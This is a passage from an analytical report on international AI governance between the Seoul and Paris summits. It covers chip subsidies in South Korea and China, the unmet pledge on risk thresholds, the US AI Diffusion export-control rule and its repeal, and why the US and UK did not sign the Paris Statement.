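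The bill had been public for two weeks before the vote, and no source explains why the committee chose 22 May. The vote was most likely unrelated to the summit, but without a deadline on record it does not fully meet the test for that verdict. FastDemocracy's *ENFORCE Act* (2024) lists the committee vote as the bill's last recorded action. The bill's failure is weak evidence of restraint after Seoul, because the bill had no Senate companion even on the day of the vote and nobody has linked its failure to the summit.

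### South Korea's chip package

South Korea's announcement on 23 May is the most striking of the fortnight because it came the day after the country's own summit ended. President Yoon Suk-yeol, who had co-chaired the leaders' session two days earlier, presented 26 trillion won ($19 billion) of support for chipmakers. He called semiconductors a field of "all-out national warfare", as the South China Morning Post's *South Korea unveils US$19-billion support package for semiconductor sector* reported. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, praised the 27 countries' work on AI safety on 22 May and attended Yoon's meeting on chips the next day, according to Park (2024), in *Korea unveils $19 bil. support package for chip industry*.

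Most of the package was to be 17 trillion won in low-interest loans to chipmakers from the state-run Korea Development Bank. The government also planned a fund of about 1 trillion won for chip designers and equipment makers, more than 5 trillion won over three years for research and training, and an extension of tax credits due to expire at the end of the year. Korean chipmakers had asked for direct grants but did not get them (Jo, 2024, *South Korea unveils W26tr support program for chip industry*). Finance Minister Choi Sang-mok replied that the tax benefits were "similar to subsidies in their character". That is fair, but companies have to repay loans, so the 26 trillion won total overstates how much the government was giving away.

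The subsidies were only partly connected to AI. South Korea already dominated memory chips, and Yoon wanted it to catch up in logic chips, which do the calculating. He mentioned AI semiconductors as part of that market. At the summit, Lee had said his government would share successful examples of low-power AI chips. Korean industrial policy may have influenced the Ministerial Statement's line about such chips, although no draft shows who proposed it.

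The government had previewed the package before the summit. On 12 May, Reuters' *South Korea prepares support package worth over $7 billion for chip industry* (2024) quoted Choi promising more than 10 trillion won, and the government was already talking about winning a chip "war". The total grew considerably over the next eleven days, during which South Korea hosted an international summit on AI safety. However, "more than 10 trillion" was a minimum, and the final figure may have counted more kinds of support.

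That growth makes it hard to argue that the summit restrained the package. "Accompanied" nearly fits, since Yoon led both events in the same week, but he announced the money at a domestic meeting on the economy, not at the summit. No known deadline required him to announce it on 23 May, since the tax credits did not expire until December. The dates show at most that Yoon saw no awkwardness in moving from one subject to the other within a day.

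He also followed through quickly. In June the finance ministry confirmed that the 17 trillion won in loans would be available from July (The Korea Times, *$12.2 bil. in loans to be available at lowest rate for chipmakers*, 2024).

### China's third chip fund

On 24 May, China incorporated the third phase of its national chip investment fund, with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). It was China's largest chip fund yet, following earlier ones in about 2014 and in 2019. The Ministry of Finance is the largest of its 19 state-owned investors, according to Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024). Unlike the Korean bank, the fund buys shares in chip companies.

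The fund must have taken more than a week to arrange, because nineteen investors had to agree on their shares. The roughly five-year gap between funds also suggests that China was following its own schedule. Gao (2024), in *Beijing answers Biden’s CHIPS Act with the $47.5 billion Big Fund III*, names the American chip restrictions as the main motive. Gao also reports that Washington was then urging allies, including South Korea, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, to tighten their own controls on China. All four had just signed the Ministerial Statement alongside the United States.

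The way the news came out is also evidence against a link with Seoul. Reporters found the fund in company registration records, and Gao's article appeared on 27 May, five days after the ministers had finished. A government that wanted to respond to the summit or benefit from the attention it drew would presumably have announced the fund itself. The most likely verdict is again "unrelated", although no document explains why the fund was registered on 24 May.

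### What happened to the promised risk thresholds

The only promise the ministers made at Seoul that anyone could check was to work on proposals for risk thresholds before the Paris summit. The British government said countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds", which is stronger than the text, where the proposals are only an "ambition". The ministers didn't say who would write the proposals, and the summit was less than nine months away.

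A threshold can take several forms. A risk threshold is based on how likely and how serious a harm is. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do and which safeguards are in place. A compute threshold is based on how much computing power was used to train the model. The ministers wanted to define both levels of risk and dangerous capabilities, so they left the choice of method open.

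The work that followed was mostly consultation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked for public views on risk thresholds for AI from 26 July to 10 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds*. It then surveyed 166 experts. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that they broadly agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that companies should not set them alone. But the experts disagreed about how to set thresholds, how many there should be and what part computing power should play. The full results came out in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit.

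Governments and experts had only a discussion of thresholds ready for the Paris summit. On 7 February 2025, three days before it began, the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session on the subject at a university campus outside the city (OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives the programme). The organisers' summary, OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposes no thresholds. It ends with open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold, and invites researchers who want to help to send an email.

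The promise was still unmet in January 2026, when *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no single authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds of the kind ministers had described.

Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argues that national self-interest derailed the summit and that Macron turned it into a showcase for French technology companies. Perrigo, in *AI regulation takes backseat* (2025), similarly links the summit's pro-business message to countries' eagerness to gain an edge. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the programme left out even the companies' progress reports on their Seoul pledges. Transformer goes too far in writing that Paris ignored the Seoul promises "entirely", since the session on thresholds was an official side event, although it was peripheral to the main programme.

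In his speech on 21 May 2024, Macron named five areas of the AI "battle": talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance. CSIS took this as a clue that safety might become a minor part of the Paris agenda. The ministers made their promise the next day, so they were relying on France, which already had other plans for the summit it would host.

Setting thresholds was also technically difficult. Aviation regulators can draw on long records of flights and failures, but AI models are new, change constantly and have many uses, so nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability of a disaster. Participants at the February session pointed out, though, that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The experts were already divided in the autumn of 2024, before the Paris summit and the change of government in Washington.

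Difficulty is only a partial excuse, because the ministers had promised proposals rather than finished limits. By February 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all set their own thresholds, and developers tended to worry about the same risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. Governments could have proposed that list as a rough first draft.

Competition probably helps explain why the subject got so little attention in Paris. It explains the missing proposals less well, because no draft that France or anyone else rejected has come to light, and the ministers had never assigned anyone to write one.

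## November 2024 to January 2025: export controls between summits

The Biden administration issued the largest round of American export controls of 2023 to 2025 while governments and experts were still only discussing the risk thresholds promised at Seoul. It announced limits on chipmaking tools and memory on 2 December 2024, 194 days after the Seoul ministers met and 70 days before the Paris summit. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, it announced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Between the Seoul summit and these controls, American officials agreed on a statement with China about AI and nuclear weapons and hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes.

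### The October memorandum

On 24 October 2024, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden had explained how he thought competition and safety fitted together. He set three objectives: to lead the world's development of safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security, and to keep building an international framework for governing AI.

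To keep the US lead in AI, Biden told agencies to help AI specialists get visas, speed up permits for data centres and power lines, and protect American AI from foreign spies. He also made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies willing to let the government test their models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous behaviour. The institute was part of the Commerce Department, which also wrote the chip controls.

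Biden justified pursuing both aims by arguing that an American lead lets like-minded countries reduce the risks of AI together, while losing it would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide". This reasoning removes the conflict between competing and cooperating only for the leading country, and a Chinese official could use it to justify a Chinese lead.

The R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* describes the memorandum as building on progress at Bletchley and Seoul. That fits the memorandum's spirit, but Biden did not include either summit's declaration when he listed the international texts that American diplomats should build on. He named a G7 code of conduct, the OECD's AI principles, a UN resolution and a declaration on military AI. He also gave the State Department 120 days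 to write a strategy for international AI norms, including how to deal with competitors. That deadline was 21 February 2025, ten days after the Paris summit ended, so he was evidently not planning around Paris. The executive order of October 2023 had required the memorandum.

### Lima and San Francisco

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the APEC gathering. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point.

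Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement together before. One reporter reminded him that China had recently refused to sign a text on the same subject at a separate meeting on military AI in Seoul. Sullivan wouldn't guess what had changed. He said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). The statement was therefore a useful first step that probably didn't require either side to give up anything it was planning to do.

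At the same meeting, Xi objected to the export controls on chips and Biden defended them. Sullivan said the administration would support the policy "until the end of this term" and would urge the next team to continue it.

Four days later, the Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. In its mission statement, the network traced its origins to the statement of intent that leaders had signed at Seoul (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Its members came from the European Commission and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China was not among them, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* had noted beforehand. The network announced more than $11 million for research, according to NIST's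 *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, making this one of the few cases where a summit promise led to an institution with a budget.

According to TIME, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the meeting that it was not smart to advance AI as quickly as possible "just because we can". Twelve days later, her department acted to slow AI development only in China.

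### The controls of 2 December and China's reply

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the December package was meant to further impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI. The package restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software for developing or producing chips, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Most of these organisations were Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), though BIS also listed suppliers and shell companies that might pass goods to Huawei or the chipmaker SMIC.

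The new limit on high-bandwidth memory filled a gap in the 2023 rules, which did not account for the memory in chips such as the H20. This memory is made of stacked chips placed beside the processor, so that data reaches the processor quickly. BIS restricted the memory itself, which Chinese chip designers needed for their own AI processors, rather than adding memory to its measure of chip speed.

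BIS used foreign direct product rules to extend some of these controls to goods made outside the United States. Under these rules, an item made abroad needs an American licence if its maker used certain American technology. The Asia Group said the rules forced other countries to comply in practice. South Korea, which had hosted the last AI summit, stood to lose a good deal because its companies dominate memory chips.

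On 3 December, China's commerce ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Antimony has both electronic and military uses. For gallium and germanium, the ban went further than China's 2023 restrictions, which had only required export licences. The ban came one day after an American export control, which makes it the clearest case of cause and effect in the period. China was responding to that control rather than to anything either country had signed.

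The United States may have held back the December package until Biden had met Xi. In 2023, officials had worried that new controls just before APEC would keep Xi away, and in 2024 the controls came 16 days after the two met. The order of events fits, but no official is on record as saying that this was the reason. If officials did wait, the leaders' meeting delayed the controls by a few weeks, and the summit declarations had nothing to do with the delay. The San Francisco meeting does not seem to have influenced the package either.

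### How the AI Diffusion rule worked

Earlier chip controls had aimed to keep even small numbers of fast chips away from China and a few other countries. The AI Diffusion rule, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), extended the controls to large numbers of chips going anywhere else. It starts by requiring a licence to export to any country the chips that already needed one for China. BIS then divided countries into three groups.

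The first group had 18 members: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the UK. Companies there could buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on improperly. The exemption depended on where the company had its headquarters as well as where the data centre was, so a Singaporean company's data centre in France would not have qualified.

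At the other extreme, BIS kept its existing policy of normally refusing licences for Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

All other countries formed the middle group. BIS would normally approve licences for each of them until the chips there reached a total processing performance of 790,000,000, a limit for the whole of 2025 to 2027, and would then normally refuse. An H100 has a total processing performance of 15,832, so the cap works out at about 49,900 H100s. The same conversion gives the rule's other allowances:

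| Allowance | Total processing performance | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's purchases in a year without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One country's cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| The cap for a country that signed a security agreement with the US | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| One approved company's chips in one country, by 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

Small orders and the chips of approved companies did not count towards the cap. To get approval, a company had to meet American security standards. A government in the middle group could therefore have a large AI industry, but mostly through companies that the US government had approved. The cap was the same for every country, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* pointed out, so India could import no more under it than Malta.

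Large cloud companies from the United States and the 18 partners could apply for a single approval covering data centres almost anywhere. In return, they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in those 19 countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

The last part of the rule covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Companies from the favoured group could still store their weights in most countries without a licence. Published weights were exempt, as were those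 of any closed model less capable than the best model with published weights. These were the first American export controls on weights. BIS relied on a 2018 export control law, without the extra authority that the ENFORCE Act would have given it.

A country that put its entire allocation of 49,900 H100s into one data centre could have trained a model large enough to fall under the weight controls, which started at 10^26 operations. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so that many could do 10^26 operations in about 23 days at full speed. Real training runs achieve well under half of that speed, so two months or more is a better estimate. BIS expected the leading models to be much larger by the time a country did this. It set the allowances for approved companies about 12 months, or "one generation", behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need.

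### The capped signatories

Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 15 were in the capped group: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Of the ten countries that signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul, only Singapore was capped. The others, apart from the United States itself, were exempt. Kenya and Singapore had also joined the safety institutes' network eight weeks earlier.

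Endorsing a declaration on safe AI evidently did not earn a country an exemption. BIS chose the 18 exempt countries for their safeguards against diverting chips and for how well their technology industries served American security interests, and they are much the same allies that a host would invite to a small leaders' session.

The rule also split the European Union, which had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations as a bloc. It exempted ten member states and capped the other 17, including Poland and Austria. On the day of the announcement, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about the restrictions on some member states, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. They did not accuse the United States of going back on the Bletchley or Seoul declarations.

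Other governments' complaints are harder to trace, but U.S. officials seem to have noticed them. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* reports that the Trump administration gave damage to diplomatic relations as one of its reasons for dropping the rule.

### Why January

The change of president on 20 January 2025 is the obvious explanation for the date of the AI diffusion rule. ArentFox Schiff called the rule a "parting blow", and Morrison Foerster made the same connection in the title of its article, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Officials were less direct than these law firms about the connection.

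The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions ten months of discussions with companies, members of Congress and allies. Officials had therefore started work by about March 2024, before the Seoul summit and long before the November election. The election can explain when they finished the rule, but not why they wanted it. Sullivan's remarks in Lima are the closest thing to an official account of the timing. He promised to support the controls until the end of the term, and said it was the administration's job to set up its successor as effectively as possible and that the new team would then make its own decisions.

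The way BIS issued the rule fits this. It put the rule into effect at once and asked for comments afterwards, with comments and compliance due on 15 May. BIS said, reasonably, that the delay in compliance would give exporters time to understand the rule. The delay also left Trump's officials to decide whether to apply a rule written under Biden. But BIS had issued the December controls in the same way, so the procedure alone is not evidence of a rush.

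The handover probably also explains the December package, though this is less certain. Raimondo had promised yearly updates, which would have put the next controls in October 2024. BIS acted more than six weeks late, and after the election it had only until the handover on 20 January.

The Paris summit does not explain the date of either measure. The Diffusion rule came 28 days before the summit, but Biden's officials would be out of office by then, and their rule capped chip exports to India, which was co-chairing the summit. An administration trying to protect the summit would be unlikely to do that. Both measures are best classed as unrelated to the AI summits. The case is stronger for the Diffusion rule because the end of a president's term is a fixed legal deadline, although no official explicitly said that it determined the date.

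### Could such controls make AI safer?

BIS defended the rule partly on safety grounds. It argued that keeping the largest clusters and the most advanced weights in a few secure places would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the technology spread. Thieves can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly, and nobody can recall them. The dangers BIS named, including helping amateurs build biological weapons, overlap with those in the Seoul ministers' statement. On this view, the Diffusion rule did more for the declarations' aims than the declarations themselves, because it had legal force and set numerical limits.

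This is a serious argument, and the twelve-month lag suggests that BIS had thought about it in some detail. But the delay would have helped only if somebody used it, and BIS did not require developers to test their models or to stop if the tests went badly. Under the October memorandum, testing remained voluntary. The rule would have slowed the spread of frontier AI while leaving American companies free to build larger models as fast as they liked.

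The rule would also have controlled only some of the ways AI spreads. BIS placed no new limits on using American models over the internet, so a customer in a capped country could still use the most powerful ones. Published weights were exempt, and if a developer anywhere released the weights of a model as capable as the best closed ones, the weight controls would stop applying to models at that level. The rule did offer better protection against theft and secret training runs abroad, which are real risks but only part of what governments had worried about at Bletchley.

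The officials who issued the rule cited American leadership in AI as well as safety. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", and Sullivan spoke of a responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership". The rule may have served both purposes. BIS tied the chip allowances to security standards and to a forecast of how fast the leading clusters would grow. The safety argument would be more convincing if BIS had tied them to safety results, for example by allowing more chip exports once developers had tested a generation of models and found it safe.

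### The end of the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one that would ensure "American AI dominance", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) noted that Nvidia and other companies had opposed the rule from the start. The same day, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls.

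A government had dropped a major competitive measure three months after a summit, which could count as restraint. But officials cited American innovation and relations with the capped countries as their reasons, and did not mention the Paris summit or any declaration. They thought the rule was a poor way to win and did not think the United States should compete less.

When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion rule, exporters were unsure whether an earlier control aimed at China still applied. The rule had moved this control, a 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, to a different part of the regulations. BIS did not confirm that the requirement still applied until it issued guidance on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). FDD (2026), a Washington think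 tank that favours tighter controls, argued that the administration had partly suspended controls on sales to Chinese firms, and took the wording of the guidance as a sign that American companies had made such sales. The guidance alone is weak evidence of such sales.

The Diffusion rule also remained formally in place after its announced withdrawal. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of it, then withdrew the rescission in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026, Congress's audit office decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion rule was still legally in effect.

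BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion rule only in November 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). By then, BIS was again requiring licences for some of the countries that the Diffusion rule would have capped. The November rule restored the earlier licence requirements and added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for American companies operating there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore had all signed at Bletchley.

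## January and February 2025: US policy changes and the Paris Statement

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, four weeks after the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule. In those four weeks the United States changed presidents and adopted a policy of "dominance" in AI. It had signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul, but it did not sign the Paris Statement. The United Kingdom, which had started the summits, did not sign it either, although China did.

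France had chosen the summit's name and themes in 2024, before the US policy changed, so the new policy was mostly not the reason the summit's focus moved from safety to investment. The policy change is a much better explanation for the missing US signature than for the text of the statement.

### Four announcements before the summit

The British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January, the same day as the Diffusion rule. Ministers promised to expand publicly owned computing power for AI twentyfold by 2030. eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* describes the plan as putting innovation first and barely mentioning safety. Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit only fourteen months earlier, though under a different prime minister, Rishi Sunak.

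On 20 January, the day Donald Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on Nvidia's H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023. Opponents of US chip controls could cite R1 as evidence that Chinese engineers had nearly caught up despite the controls, while supporters could reply that they had done so with chips that a better-written rule would have kept out of China in 2022.

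The next day, Trump hosted the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle at the White House, where they announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Because the president had backed the plan, other governments could reasonably see it as part of American policy. It was not strictly a competitive measure, since companies were to pay for it, not the government.

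Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 AI order on his first day back in office and signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January. The new order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and directed officials to find and undo actions under the old order that conflicted with that policy. It also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan, which set the deadline at 22 July, more than five months after the summit.

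The change of president is enough to explain the dates of Stargate and the executive order. New presidents often make announcements in their first week in office, and the constitution sets the date of the inauguration. Both are best classed as unrelated to the Paris summit. The British plan had no known deadline of this kind, but nobody has linked its date to the summit.

DeepSeek probably had little influence on any of the three. R1 appeared a week after the British plan and only one day before Stargate, and investors did not react strongly until 27 January, when Nvidia's share price fell by 17 per cent. By then Trump had signed his order. The model had more influence on the mood in Paris, where leaders were backing national AI champions partly in response to it.

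### What France had already planned

The French summit's title had already dropped "safety" more than three months before the American election. On 19 July 2024, the host of the Washington AI Network's podcast (2024) introduced Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, as the leader of what the French were calling an "AI Action Summit". Tech Policy Press' *From safety to action* reports the reasons she gave on the podcast. She thought that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and discourages people from taking the initiative. After two summits, the organisers also wanted to show that they were "not just meeting to meet".

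The agenda dates from the same period. France divided the work among five groups, which met regularly from the summer of 2024, according to an Élysée text that IEU Monitoring (2025) reproduced. In November, the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research (2024) listed the five themes as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, the main subject at Bletchley, was to be part of one of these themes in Paris.

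France also had competitive aims well before Trump returned to office. In 2024 its AI Commission, an expert group whose report the French government published, called for €5 billion of public investment a year for five years, which it considered necessary for France to become a leading country in AI. The same report proposed a World AI Organization to evaluate and oversee AI systems, so the commission evidently thought France could pursue both AI leadership and AI governance.

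*The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, attributes a shift away from safety to the race between the United States and China. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) also describes a significant change from earlier policymaking. Both are right about the direction, but the race was already under way during the Bletchley and Seoul summits, whereas the host changed in the summer of 2024.

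### How governments settled the text

EU documents show the Statement's progress almost week by week. The events on the right of the table are for comparison, and most had no known connection with the drafting.

| Date | Work on the Statement | National policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2024 | EU governments authorise the European Commission to negotiate | The US tightens chip controls on China |
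| 14 January 2025 | EU delegations discuss a draft | The Diffusion rule and the British plan had come out the day before |
| 21 January | EU delegations discuss the draft again | Trump had taken office the day before; companies announce Stargate |
| 23 January | | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 |
| 30 January | Date on the leaked draft | |
| 31 January | EU delegations hold a third discussion | |
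| 4 February | The Commission submits the final version | |
| 6 February | All EU governments approve it | |
| 11 February | France publishes the signed Statement | Vance speaks; the EU launches InvestAI |

The Commission revised the text to reflect comments from EU governments, according to the Council of the European Union. It then asked them to approve it by written procedure, in which governments vote by correspondence instead of at a meeting. The vote opened on 5 February and ended at 19:09 the next day, with every delegation in favour (Council of the European Union, *End of written procedure*, 2025). Italy added a reservation about the proposed platform for public-interest AI, saying it did not yet know enough to decide whether to join.

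So the EU had agreed to the text five days before the American vice-president, JD Vance, addressed the summit, and his speech cannot have weakened it. American diplomats could still have influenced the text earlier, and the leaked draft helps to narrow down when.

Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces a complete draft of the Statement, dated 30 January. The draft is almost identical to the published version apart from details such as the number of countries taking part, with the same six priorities and single commitment to address risks. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". Transformer also correctly predicted that the United States was unlikely to sign.

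The sentence about mapping AI governance disappeared after EU governments had approved it. The wording that replaced it was already in the draft of 30 January, so the organisers seem to have gone back to an earlier version, unless two versions were circulating at once. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes the mapping, so the subject was moved to another document, not abandoned. Singh and Verdier, an Indian and a French official, led a working group on governance that included 29 states and met for seven months. The move is the only known late change of substance, and there is no sign that Washington asked for it.

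The organisers had already made larger cuts. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 4 February that they had again lowered their ambitions on human rights, jobs, the environment and global governance. If Hersey's documents contained the version that the EU was about to approve, most of these cuts must have come before 30 January, because the text hardly changed after that. Some may have come after Trump took office on 20 January. A draft from before he took office would show how much the text had changed by the end of the month. EU delegations discussed one on 14 January, but the leaked draft is too late to show this.

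Hersey gives one reason to doubt that the organisers were simply trying to satisfy Washington. The early February documents gave the United Nations a prominent role and the OECD a smaller one, which the Trump administration is unlikely to have asked for.

### From catastrophic harm to inclusive AI

At Bletchley, governments had warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They also recognised the risk of "unintended issues of control" (quoted in Transformer), meaning that a system might not do what people intend. The Paris Statement mentions neither danger and uses the word "risks" only once, in the sentence on information integrity.

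The Paris Statement's main description of good AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", which makes safety one of seven desirable qualities. The Bletchley Declaration had linked safety to specific risks, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biotechnology. The Paris Statement goes into more detail about digital divides, energy use and labour markets, and its signatories promised observatories to study the last two.

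A government could agree with both texts, since it can help poorer countries use AI and still consider AI dangerous. But the organisers played down the danger. Transformer reports that Bouverot had recently called catastrophic risks "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. According to RUSI, delegates heard a similar message about existential risk in the opening address, while experts presented security threats and company safety frameworks in nearby hotels. Scientists had published the first International AI Safety Report, with contributions from more than a hundred people, on 29 January, twelve days before the summit, so the organisers had material on the subject.

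### How many countries signed

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the Statement, for a total of 60 signatories. The French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists them all, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same list in English.

News reports gave several other figures, and most of them are easy to explain:

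- Fifty-seven is the number of different countries in the Élysée's English release, which lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* also reported 57, but counted the Vatican separately, which brings the total back to 58.
- The 60 "countries" in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* include the EU and the African Union Commission.
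- Sixty-one appears in AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025), which attributes it to the Élysée, and in CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. Neither of the Élysée's lists supports it. The European Commission is number 61 in the English release, which may be where the figure came from.

The total in the English release is 73 because it includes 15 organisations, among them the UN, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face. The French version includes only two of them, the EU and the African Union Commission.

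All 27 EU member states signed individually and make up nearly half of the signatory countries. Of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 signed in Paris. The United States, the UK, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey are missing from the list of signatories. RUSI writes that several countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign, but a country's absence from the list does not prove that it refused. The last four countries attracted far less attention than the United States and the UK.

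### Why the United States did not sign

The United States never gave an official reason for not signing the Paris Statement, and Law Gazette reported that it declined to do so. The closest substitute is Vance's speech on 11 February. In his *Remarks* (2025), he said he had not come to talk about AI safety but "to talk about AI opportunity". He promised to ensure that "the most powerful AI systems are built in the US", with American chips, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. He also cited Trump's executive order and the coming action plan, and invited other countries to follow the American approach.

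These remarks explain why the administration would not want a safety treaty, but the Paris Statement is not one. It contains no new regulation, and one of its priorities is to make innovation thrive. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

RUSI cites a more specific report in The Times that the United States had insisted the Statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If so, the organisers refused two of the three demands. The Statement refers repeatedly to UN bodies and agreements, and it welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use. It does not mention existential risk, but the French organisers would probably have left that out without American pressure.

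The US decision not to sign the Paris Statement is the clearest case so far of a summit text that "followed" national policy. The Biden administration had signed a declaration at Seoul in May 2024 for "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI, so the word "inclusive" had not been an obstacle then. Trump changed the policy between 20 and 23 January, and the United States did not sign in Paris on 11 February. The order of events and the reported objections both fit this interpretation. There is no official explanation, so the conclusion rests partly on inference, but no other explanation fits nearly as well.

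Vance also promoted a competitive policy at the summit. The word "accompanied" nearly fits this, but Trump had adopted the policy in Washington almost three weeks earlier, and Vance does not seem to have added any new measure to it.

### Why Britain did not sign

The British government did give reasons. A spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the text but that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal adequately with national security. Five months later, a minister repeated this explanation to the House of Lords almost word for word (Twycross (2025)).

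The prime minister's spokesperson, asked whether Britain was following the American lead, said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. Downing Street also told the BBC, "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest".

There are reasons to doubt Britain's explanation for not signing. Britain wrote the Bletchley Declaration, which is not very practical about global governance either. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. Bradley had also suggested following Washington, telling Transformer before the summit that Britain should "strongly consider also declining" if the Americans did not sign. Afterwards UKAI, a trade body, welcomed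 the refusal partly because it left Britain able to work closely with American partners.

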